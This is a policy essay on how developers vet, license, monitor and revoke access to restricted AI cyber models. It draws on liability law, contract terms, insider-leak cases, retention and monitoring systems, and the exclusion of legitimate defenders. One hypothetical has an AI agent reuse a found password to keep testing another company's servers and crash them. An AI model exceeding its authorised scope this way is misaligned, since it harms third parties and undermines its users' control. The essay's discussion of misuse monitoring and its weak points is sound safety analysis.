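Joint vetting mainly makes it easier to identify who sent a request. Under institutional licensing, the developer may see only that a request came from the hospital. OpenAI's participant terms, as of August, define approved credentials as an organisation's ID, its API keys and specific user IDs. A user ID identifies one seat, but several people or programs can share a key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires API customers, by default, to list the internet addresses they will send requests from. The list helps show that a request came from the hospital's network, but not who sent it.

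The hospital is better placed to demand an explanation. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans to tell users that their employer can access and control what they submit. The analyst therefore knows that her head of security could read her prompts, which may deter her from misuse even if he seldom reads them.

An investigator would also want to know whether the analyst meant to use the restricted capability. According to OpenAI, current versions of Codex, its coding tool, have a Daybreak switch that is off by default. If the analyst turned it on that night, she could hardly claim that she got fewer refusals by accident. The evidence of intent is weaker when a program uses an API key, because a colleague may have written the setting into the program months earlier.

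### What each party can lose

Lawyers call someone *judgment-proof* if she can't pay for the harm she causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people take too little care, because they ignore losses beyond what they own.

For example, a freelance tester could spend $2,000 worth of her time confirming that every system on her list belongs to her client. Suppose this removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. The check prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if the tester owns only $200,000, she can't lose more than that, and the check saves her just $20 in expected liability. She may still do it out of conscience or to protect her reputation, but the threat of a lawsuit gives her almost no reason to.

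An institution with $50 million would save $5,000 in expected liability, so it would pay for the check. It would still skip a check that cost $7,000, even though that check would also be worth doing.

Financial liability deters deliberate misuse even less. A person with $200,000 loses the same amount whether she does $1 million of damage or $100 million. Prison can deter people who have no money, and Shavell saw this as a reason for criminal penalties. But a prosecutor has to identify and reach the culprit, which may be hard if she is a bug hunter on another continent.

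A developer could require freelancers to carry liability insurance, since those with too few assets to pay a court judgment have little reason to buy it otherwise. Insurance would help pay for accidents, and an insurer might ask useful questions about a freelancer's methods. However, policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance would do little about misuse by an analyst with a grudge.

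### When liability makes an employer watch

The hospital has more to lose than the analyst, but it doesn't decide what she types. Liability therefore has to work indirectly, by giving the hospital a reason to choose its users carefully and read their logs. It will do so if preventing misuse this way saves more in expected penalties than it costs.

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen found a problem with this reasoning in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters employees from committing offences, but it also makes the offences they do commit more likely to come to light, and the company pays for those. If the second effect is larger, liability discourages companies from monitoring.

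The table illustrates this with invented figures for the hospital. The last row assumes that the hospital reports whatever it finds and gets a lower penalty in return.

| | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that it comes to light | Penalty for the hospital | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log reviews | 2% | 20% | $10 million | $40,000 |
| Log reviews | 1% | 80% | $10 million | $80,000 |
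| Log reviews and a lower penalty for reporting | 1% | 80% | $2 million | $16,000 |

In the second row, reviewing logs halves the misuse but doubles the hospital's expected penalty, even before the cost of the reviewers. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore prefer not to review them. With the lower penalty, log reviews save it $24,000 a year. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later argued for liability that rewards companies for monitoring, reporting and cooperating.

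Arlen's problem is less serious when the developer keeps its own logs, because misuse may then be discovered even if the hospital doesn't look for it. It is most serious with customers that have zero data retention, because they can avoid incriminating themselves by not looking for misuse.

### What the contracts require

The contracts determine which of these incentives the hospital faces. The table compares OpenAI's August terms for organisations with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the rules of its Cyber Verification Program. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses.

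| | OpenAI's cyber programme | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms? | Someone with authority to sign for the customer | An account owner or administrator with authority to bind the organisation |
| What does the customer attest? | The application is accurate and the customer has obtained all necessary internal approvals | It has the security controls that its tier requires |
| Who indemnifies whom? | The customer covers third-party claims against OpenAI over use that breaks the programme's terms | The customer covers third-party claims against Anthropic over its inputs or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies |
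| Does a cap apply to that indemnity? | No | No |
| What must the customer report? | Suspected unauthorised access, any unapproved use, and changes to the application | A compromised or attacked account |
| What can the developer do? | Whatever it considers necessary, including ending access without a refund | Warn the customer, slow or narrow its access, or suspend or end it |

The person who signs OpenAI's form confirms that, after proper inquiry, its contents are correct to the best of her knowledge. In Lavinda's case, the university's IT department had sent only an automated ticket, so an honest signatory would have had to wait before signing. But the customer bears the liability, and the signatory may have left the hospital by the time of the attack.

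OpenAI's terms require the hospital to report the analyst immediately once it suspects that she used the model for an unapproved purpose. Anthropic's general terms require a customer to notify the company when it believes that its account has been compromised, and it isn't obvious that an analyst who uses her own login has compromised the account. Applicants to the verification programme also accept separate terms, which could require more. The general terms also require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

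A report of suspected misuse is more useful if the contract specifies what counts as approved use. OpenAI's biology terms limit an institution to research that it has authorised and described in its application, and failing to update the application is a material breach. A researcher whose use is questioned can therefore point to a project, and the institution can check whether it approved that project. A description as broad as "defensive security work" would make it much harder to tell whether a particular use was approved.

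The indemnities mainly protect the developers. If the billing company sued OpenAI and won $100 million, the hospital would owe OpenAI that amount, but a hospital with $50 million couldn't pay it all. If the billing company sued the hospital instead, the indemnity wouldn't help the company collect. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally make such promises, which could include some public hospitals. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract.

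Individuals make similar promises. ConductAtlas quotes terms under which users indemnify Anthropic against claims and expenses from any breach. But a user who owns $200,000 can pay at most $200,000 of a $100 million claim.

Feldman and colleagues observe that relying on institutions to vet users reduces the developer's risk. But they still expect developers to monitor use themselves, and an unlimited indemnity from the institution fits badly with that division of work. If OpenAI could have spotted the attack from an unusual burst of traffic while the hospital's head of security was asleep, it makes little sense for the hospital to bear the whole cost.

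The contracts also don't address Arlen's problem. Neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's general terms promise a lighter sanction to a customer that reports its own analyst. Both companies are free to be lenient, but a hospital deciding whether to read its logs can't count on that. The companies could easily add a sentence promising that a customer that reports promptly will normally lose only the seat concerned, and this could make a real difference.

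### What a victim can claim

The billing company signed none of these contracts, so it has to rely on general law. Its claim against the analyst is strong but worth little. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to deliberately damage someone else's computers, punishable by up to ten years in prison for a first offence and more if people are hurt. It also lets victims sue for compensation.

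The hospital's position is less clear. American employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, but an analyst who attacks her former employer out of spite is probably acting for herself, even if she does it at her desk. The billing company would then have to show that the hospital was careless, for example because it ignored warnings about her. In the Roth case, prosecutors charged the professor and not his university, whereas Texas A&M paid its $1 million for its own failures.

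The hacking law expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design, but the billing company could still sue the developer for negligence under state law. A court might decide, however, that the analyst's crime caused the damage, rather than the developer's carelessness. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses such as unsent bills. The developer could cite its vetting as proof of care, but the billing company could cite it as proof that the developer knew someone might do this.

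The developer may not have to report the misuse to the government either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A $100 million attack on a billing company would probably fall below that threshold.

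Of two Senate bills introduced in 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims bring federal product-liability claims against developers, for example over an unreasonably dangerous design. It would also make customers liable in some cases for intentionally misusing a system. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals use AI to serve clients, as long as the developers published specified information about their models. It seems aimed at doctors and lawyers, and may not cover security testers. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

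### Many hands and an AI agent

So far the analyst has been clearly to blame. Suppose instead that she meant no harm and asked the agent to test only the hospital's systems. The agent found a password that also opened the billing company's servers, continued testing there, and crashed them.

Anthropic's Usage Policy makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its rules, including when the agents act through browsers or connected systems. This gives the user a reason to set tight limits before she starts an agent. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A criminal case looks unlikely, because the analyst never intended to enter or damage anyone else's system.

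Other people contributed too. An administrator hadn't restricted outgoing traffic, the head of security had stopped reading the logs, and the developer's classifier had let the requests through. Any of them could have prevented the crash, and each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result.

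One approach is to name a responsible person in advance. OpenAI advises new Daybreak customers to decide before they begin who will run their first workflow and who will review it. It also tells them to keep humans involved in high-impact findings and fixes. Anthropic requires a company officer's sign-off for client work. When customers use Claude for medical or legal advice, Anthropic's Usage Policy requires a qualified person to review the advice and remain responsible for it. Security testing isn't among the uses that require this review, although an agent with a working exploit can do as much damage as bad legal advice.

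Naming an officer solves the problem of identification, because everyone knows whom to ask. It also solves part of the problem of explanation, since she can't reply that it was somebody else's job. Penalties are more difficult. If the hospital's chief executive cut the budget for log reviews, punishing the officer would be unfair and would leave the cause in place. Managers might also appoint a junior employee to have somebody to blame.

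The officer therefore needs the power to stop the work. On OpenAI's system, only the owner of an API organisation can change a project's Daybreak setting, and only a workspace owner can change it for people who sign in through ChatGPT. An officer with neither role could see the problem in the logs but would have to find a colleague to turn off the access. Developers could require the officer to have those roles, and could hold her responsible only for failures she had the power to prevent.

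### Revoking one seat or a whole organisation

After the original attack, the developer could revoke the analyst's seat or the hospital's entire approval. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend all or part of a service. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Anthropic can also restrict or end a customer's participation in the verification programme at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

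Revoking one seat removes the analyst who misused it and lets the other five keep working. Anthropic's Usage Policy also forbids customers to give a banned person access through another account, so the hospital couldn't let her back in that way. But losing one seat would barely affect the hospital, so the threat gives it little reason to supervise the others.

Revoking the whole approval would hurt the hospital far more, but the hospital may not believe that the developer would do it. A threat is credible only if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Cutting off a hospital or a grid operator would leave it less able to find flaws in its own systems, and patients or households could suffer for something that one employee did. The developer would also lose a customer and might be blamed for the next successful attack.

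OpenAI's commitments make this threat harder to believe. It has a $1 billion programme for essential services, and in September it also offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to help defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national cyber response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and the energy sector. If one Ukrainian official misused their access, OpenAI would be very reluctant to cut off that official's colleagues during a war.

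The threat of a ban is more believable against a small testing firm, because its clients can hire another firm. Bans therefore deter the most easily replaced customers more than those with access to the most important systems. Feldman and colleagues add that competition also makes developers hesitate to impose bans.

A developer could make its threats more credible by choosing smaller ones. It could stop the hospital from adding users, move it to a lower tier, or require an outside reviewer at the hospital's expense. It could also replace direct access with a service that delivers only patches, so the hospital would still get help fixing its software flaws. Anthropic automatically suspends organisations that exceed their seat limit, and this threat is credible because software carries it out and the customer can quickly reverse it.

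Revoking an institution's whole approval would then be a last resort for its own failures. Feldman and colleagues would reserve it for institutions that repeatedly vouch for problematic users or fail to deal with misconduct. Even if a hospital hid an attack, a developer might need to phase out the hospital's access over several weeks so that another defender could take over.

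## Misuse by insiders

The hospital analyst who attacked her former employer was an insider because she used her own login to misuse a genuine seat. In the developer's logs, insider misuse can look the same as three other problems that need different remedies.

| | Who is using the model? | What went wrong? | Who could most easily prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider misuse | An approved user | She betrayed her employer's trust | Her employer |
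| Stolen credentials | An outsider with an approved user's login or key | Somebody failed to protect the login | The employer's IT staff, or the developer through stricter sign-in rules |
| Fraudulent applicant | Somebody who lied to get approval | The developer believed the lie | The developer |
| Diversion to a client | A customer of the approved organisation | The organisation shared what it had agreed to keep to itself | The organisation's managers, unless they ordered it |

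Managers would usually want to stop an insider, because she acts against their organisation. But a testing firm may profit from letting a client use one of its accounts, in which case warning its managers would achieve nothing.

When a developer licenses the hospital, the hospital takes over the job of judging the six analysts and usually knows them better, but the analysts still have the same grudges and debts. A licence can also give access to people whom nobody considered when the hospital applied, such as a contractor covering someone's leave.

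### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and making 17 ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, and concludes that he acted alone. Ivins took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the case.

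The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, took no view on anyone's guilt. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. This weakens the Justice Department's case but does not refute it, because the case also relied on his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing, his skills, his emails and his behaviour during the investigation.

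Officials failed to vet Ivins properly, whether or not he was guilty. In 2009 a federal judge ordered a panel of psychiatric experts to review his records, according to Lawfare. The panel found that he had a long history of mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980. Had officials known, they would have had to refuse him a secret-level clearance and therefore access to anthrax, CBS News (2011) reports. He had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). But the panel, quoted by Good Morning America, concluded that anyone who pursued the information would have found it "readily available in the medical record".

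The panel had the benefit of hindsight because it already knew that Ivins's file mattered. Many people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone, so a rule against all of them would mostly exclude harmless scientists. The criticism that nobody followed up is stronger. Checks on the institute would not have revealed anything about Ivins, and the check on him could have worked only if somebody had read his records. The suitability rules for Tier 1 agents now make employers responsible for assessing and monitoring workers with access to these agents.

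The flask could also be linked only to a group of people rather than to one person, a problem AI customers could easily repeat by sharing an API key. Investigators did not trace the spores to the flask until 2007, and then had to rule out everyone else who could have used it. They had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute whom they later cleared. The government paid him $5.82 million to settle a privacy lawsuit. Separate logins would therefore help investigators identify a culprit and protect innocent colleagues from suspicion.

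An institution may also give the culprit access to the evidence. In December 2001, staff at the institute where Ivins worked opened and examined one of the anthrax letters. If a developer asks a hospital's security team to investigate suspicious requests, the person who sent them may be on that team.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance. The House intelligence committee later reported that he had taken 1.5 million documents, but he disputed the report's findings. His supporters regard him as a whistleblower, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that one programme he had exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, exceeded what the law allowed. Whatever the merits of his decision, he used his authorised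 access in a way that his employer and the government had forbidden.

Snowden and his employer, Booz Allen, both had clearances, so both the individual and the institution had been vetted. USIS, the firm accused of skipping quality reviews, had carried out one of his background checks. But even a flawless investigation might have found little. By his own account, he acted because of what he saw at work, and a check done before someone starts a job can't detect an intention they form later.

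Broad access made Snowden's leak much larger than it would otherwise have been. He had worked as a systems administrator, a job that can give someone access to far more files than they have any reason to read. After the leaks, the NSA's director announced plans to cut about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators and to require two people for some sensitive tasks. An AI customer could similarly require a second person's approval before an administrator gives herself a seat.

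### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira did computer support for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. He shared classified documents in online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023. A federal judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors had told him to stop looking at material he didn't need. Some people in his chain of command knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, the Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023. A few knew most of the story but withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general found that the leaks might have ended months earlier if any of them had reported everything they knew.

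An employer's main advantage is that it can watch the person, but this helps little if supervisors don't report what they see. Continuous vetting relies on records such as arrests, so it would not have detected the notes he took at his desk. The supervisors' fear of reporting is also relevant to AI developers, because a head of security who expects one report to end access for all six analysts has a reason to wait for more proof.

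According to the inspector general, Teixeira's unit also never learned of potentially worrying details from his clearance investigation, because he had passed. A developer that checked named users itself would have to decide whether to tell a user's employer about a borderline result. Telling the employer could make an innocent person lose her job, but saying nothing would leave her supervisor less prepared.

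All three cases are famous because the vetting failed, so they don't show how often employers stop an insider before any harm occurs.

### The arithmetic of seats

Nobody knows what share of approved people would misuse access, but suppose it is one in 10,000. The chance that a group of *n* approved people includes at least one person who would misuse it is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Approved users (illustrative) | Chance of at least one misuser | Average number of misusers |
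|---|---|---|
| One team of 25 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| One team of 75 | 0.75% | 0.0075 |
| 200 teams of 25 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 teams of 25 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 teams of 75 | More than 99.9% | 7.5 |

A hospital could reasonably decide that a 0.25% risk of misuse does not justify hiring someone to read logs. But a developer with a thousand such customers should expect misuse at at least one of them, and so has a reason to insist on supervision that few customers would pay for on their own.

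A cap of 25 seats instead of 75 cuts the average number of misusers by two-thirds, as long as the people left out don't get access elsewhere. If the same 75,000 people are split into 3,000 teams of 25, the average number of misusers among them is still 7.5. A smaller team is also easier to supervise. A reviewer with time to read 100 requests a day could read four from each of 25 people, but only one or two from each of 75.

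A cap on seats does not limit the damage one person can do, because an analyst with one seat can run many AI agents at once. Caps work better alongside limits on what each user can reach. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access.

The figures in the table also hold only if misusers are no more likely than anyone else to get a seat. At the same rate, a hospital with 2,000 staff has an 18% chance of employing at least one person who would misuse access. If such a person always managed to get a seat, the risk would be 18% whether the cap was 25 or 75. Most of the 2,000 could not pass for security analysts, so the real risk would be much lower. But a hospital that gives seats to whoever asks gains less from a cap than one that chooses its team by the work that needs doing.

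### Known misuse of restricted models

In the best-documented case, a handful of people in a private online chat group began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the breach. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group demonstrated its access to Bloomberg, which reported two weeks after the announcement that the group could still use the model. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

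Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's systems, but it does not appear to have published the outcome. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach as much to a failure of the vendor's security as to a failure of Anthropic's control over its model. That seems fair, though customers had no say in Anthropic's choice of vendor.

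If the contractor's employee knowingly helped the group, the employee's conduct was insider misuse and the group's own use was diversion. The case also shows that counting seats at approved customers leaves out some of the people with access. Evaluators, cloud providers and other suppliers may be able to reach a model even though they are not among the defenders the developer set up the programme for.

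David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. At the illustrative rate, a group of 5,000 people would have only a 39% chance of including a misuser, but leaks are probably much more common than attacks, because someone who would never attack a hospital might still show a secret model to friends. Lindner also inferred that China must already have obtained the model. The breach is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it included a contractor, an advantage that a foreign government may have lacked.

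There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an approved customer's employee using a restricted model for an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse of either model among its cases was one attempt at distillation. This is mildly reassuring, but few people had Mythos during those months. If one user in 10,000 would misuse it, a group of 5,000 would more likely than not include no such user. An insider whose requests resembled her normal work might also have escaped notice.

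Stolen credentials are a more common problem. Anthropic describes attackers who used one victim's key for about three weeks, and a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. These cases involved its less restricted models. The thieves saved money, and the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. A developer that saw an attack from a hospital's key might therefore suspect an innocent analyst there.

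Anthropic also found criminals trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get an unreleased Claude model. As restricted models become more valuable, criminals may find it easier to bribe someone with authorised access than to break in, although Anthropic does not describe such a case.

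### What the developer and the employer can see

Neither the developer nor the employer can see every sign of misuse.

| Sign of misuse | Can the developer see it? | Can the employer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts and answers | Yes, while it keeps them | Only if it has the logs and reads them |
| The same pattern at several organisations | Yes, if it can compare their records | No |
| No permission from the target's owner | Rarely | Usually |
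| A grudge, or a sudden need for money | No | Sometimes |
| Someone copying an answer to a private device | No | Sometimes |

Suppose a hospital analyst asks for an exploit against a billing program at two in the morning. The AI developer sees a plausible request from an approved team that may well work nights. Her head of security would recognize the danger, because he knows that the hospital doesn't use that program and that she once worked for the company that runs it. But he is asleep and hasn't checked the logs for a month. To catch her, someone has to bring the request to his attention.

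The developer can do this only if it has kept records. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, which is long enough to connect a week of odd requests but not to investigate an old incident. Texas A&M reported its infected laboratory worker 14 months late. By then, a developer would have deleted its records unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. Hospitals that expect to investigate their own staff should keep logs for longer.

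### The privacy objection

A security team's prompts may describe flaws that the hospital hasn't fixed, and some could contain patient data. Banks and law firms have secrets that their own rules forbid them to share with outsiders. The mandatory retention that Anthropic introduced in June overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Companies objected that this made it hard to use the best models for sensitive work (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

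Retaining customer data also creates a risk that the developer's own insiders will steal it. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and nothing suggests that customer data were involved. But *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

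According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. These limits are sensible, but customers mostly have to trust that Anthropic enforces them. Eligible organisations can rely less on trust because they can also get their own audit logs and control the encryption keys.

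An exemption from retention removes most of this privacy risk, but also the developer's ability to review past requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with a temporary exemption for Fable. A classifier can therefore still block a dangerous request as the analyst makes it, but it may miss a series of requests that each look harmless.

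The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated flags, which Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models on Amazon's cloud, doesn't yet support. For now, only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there, so Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards on Bedrock only for customers whose past requests it cannot review. The exemption is no evidence that these customers read their own logs, though they may well be large and careful.

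### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer to the privacy objection is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It was still not generally available when Mythos 5.2 came out in November. It works in four steps:

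1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys if it wants.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. The system sends any warning directly to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

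The Stack points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, so Willing's headline announcing the end of mandatory retention is not quite accurate. The new policy changes who holds the data and who reads the flagged conversations. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

The design seems right for insider misuse at an honest organisation. Software reads everything at all hours, and the warning reaches someone who can find out whether the hospital had permission for the test. The design may also reduce the temptation not to look, because a hospital that had ignored a warning could hardly claim ignorance.

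The design works badly if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. A front company would receive the warnings about its own conduct, and so would a firm passing results to a forbidden client. Anthropic could still block requests in real time, but without human review it would have less evidence for deciding whether to end the organisation's access. This makes the original check on the institution more important.

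A warning could also fail at an honest hospital if it goes to the wrong person. The security team is the natural recipient, but its members are also the most likely to have access to the model. The hospital should send each warning to at least two people, one of whom has no access and doesn't report to the head of security. A compliance officer might not understand an exploit, but she could ask who requested it and refuse to close the case until she got an answer. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic could also require the hospital to report within a day or two how it had resolved each warning, which the hospital could do without sharing any prompts.

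## Who is left out, and who decides

Checks strict enough to stop impostors also turn away people who would have done no harm. Who loses out depends largely on whether individuals or institutions are vetted.

| Applicant | Individual vetting | Institutional licensing | Joint vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance bug hunter with a passport | Can qualify | Left out | Needs a client or sponsor |
| Volunteer who maintains a popular program | Can qualify | Left out, unless a foundation takes her on | Needs a sponsor |
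| Two-person testing firm | Each tester can qualify | May lack the audits and certificates | The same, and both testers need checks |
| Biologist at a little-known university in a poorer country | May lack the expected public record | The developer may not recognise the university | Faces both problems |
| Hospital analyst without an accepted ID | Left out | Can get a seat | Left out, if the developer checks users' IDs |

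Nobody seems to have measured what share of software flaws independent researchers find, but bug bounties give a rough idea. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had paid $17 million to 344 researchers in 59 countries over the previous year. Some of them work for security firms and so aren't independent, but the count leaves out people who report flaws without payment.

In 2022 Harvard researchers and the Linux Foundation published a census of widely used open-source code. In nearly a quarter of the leading projects they examined, one developer had written more than 80% of the code added in a year. A rule that gives access only to organisations could therefore exclude the person who best understands a program that thousands of companies run.

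Vetting individuals also excludes some legitimate users. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though few of them are likely to apply for a model that writes exploits. Excluding researchers who publish under a pseudonym is probably a bigger problem. Such a researcher may have a valid passport and an excellent record, but nothing public connects the two, and she may fear a lawsuit or retaliation from her own government if she connects them. A developer could privately confirm that the record is hers by asking her to post a code from her pseudonymous account.

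In biology, Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over people at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their evidence comes from interviews and a workshop, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The bias arises because a reviewer in San Francisco, for example, recognises Stanford's email domain but has to spend time looking up a university in Malawi.

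One interviewee wanted a human to evaluate what applicants submit, because automated checks handle unusual cases poorly, but OpenAI prefers automated checks for fairness. Both concerns are reasonable, and a developer could largely address both by letting software approve the easy cases and having a person review anyone the software rejects.

### The security cost of exclusion

Excluding honest people is unfair to them, and it also makes everyone else less safe if those people would have found flaws that now stay open. In the imaginary programme used earlier for individual vetting, screening stopped 16 malicious applicants and turned away 999 honest ones. Suppose one in ten of the honest applicants would have found a serious flaw that they can't find with the public model, and in half of those cases nobody else would have found it in time. The screening then leaves about 50 serious flaws open.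 It isn't obvious whether 50 open flaws are worse than 16 attackers with a restricted model, and a developer that counts only the attackers will set its checks too strictly.

The security benefit of restricting a capability and the harm to excluded defenders both shrink with time. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by six to nine months. Once an open model can do the same work, vetting no longer keeps the ability from attackers, and excluded defenders can use the open model too. The Stimson Center accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but concludes that governments and companies should put more effort into patching and resilience. The lag may be longer for the most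 dangerous abilities, because closed models still have an advantage in the hardest reasoning about exploits, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Exclusion can also push people towards models that nobody monitors. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects restrictions to make countries in the Global South more reluctant to rely on closed American models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If an honest laboratory in a poorer country fails a developer's checks and downloads an open model instead, no developer sees its requests. The checks have then reduced oversight of that laboratory, and they might also reduce oversight of dishonest users.

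Project Glasswing had partners in more than fifteen countries, so RUSI goes too far when it describes everyone outside the United States as left out. But after the June export controls, allies' worries are understandable.

### Sponsors, grants and reviewed results

Developers can reply that people who fail the checks may still benefit, because a sponsor can vouch for them, a grant can pay for their access, or an approved company can send them results.

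Sponsorship works best for people who are already fairly visible, but a bounty platform could also sponsor lesser-known bug hunters once it has confirmed several of their reports.

Even a long public record can mislead a sponsor. XZ Utils is a program that many Linux systems use to compress files, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust, became a co-maintainer, and hid a backdoor in the program in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer. A foundation that judged maintainers by their contributions would probably have been as willing to sponsor Jia Tan as Collin.

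Grants help people who can't afford access, but they don't make a lone maintainer eligible for Daybreak Red. Anthropic donated money and usage credits when it launched Glasswing, and OpenAI also subsidises access. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host biology tools and manage access to them. That would help small laboratories that lack the hardware or expertise to run a tool themselves.

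Reviewed results reach the most people, because no one needs approval to receive a patch. They are less useful to a volunteer who receives forty reports of flaws and has only her evenings to fix them, unless each report comes with a working patch.

Scan results also can't replace independent research, because a system's owner usually decides what to scan. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that an attacker could interfere with his insulin pump by radio. The manufacturer hadn't asked him to look. A service that scans only a customer's own code could have found that flaw only if the manufacturer had chosen to look for it.

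These substitutes seem to work fairly well for organisations that want their systems fixed and for maintainers whom a foundation knows, but they work badly for people who look for flaws nobody has asked them to find.

### Developers as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access, and both make money from those they admit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the early Mythos model. Security vendors were eager to build such models into their products. In Axios' view, selective access lets the companies sell hacking abilities while keeping them away from attackers.

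Commercial interests could distort admissions in two ways. A bank with 75 seats brings in more money than a volunteer and costs less to vet per user, so a developer may be too generous to the bank and neglect the volunteer. A developer that sells its own security tools may also have a reason to refuse competitors. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code for flaws, as do the products of some companies that might apply for Mythos. No public evidence shows that either developer has refused a rival for this reason, but outsiders could hardly tell without figures on refusals.

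The developers' best defence is that nobody else can act quickly enough or has enough information. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within days, whereas a security clearance takes months. Developers also hold most of the logs, and Anthropic used its own to find the attackers who were using stolen keys. A regulator that had to ask for those logs would probably have acted later.

This is a good argument for letting developers check applicants and suspend accounts, but a much weaker one for letting them write the criteria or make the final decision on refusals, because neither has to be done quickly. The argument also weakens as developers let more customers keep their own records.

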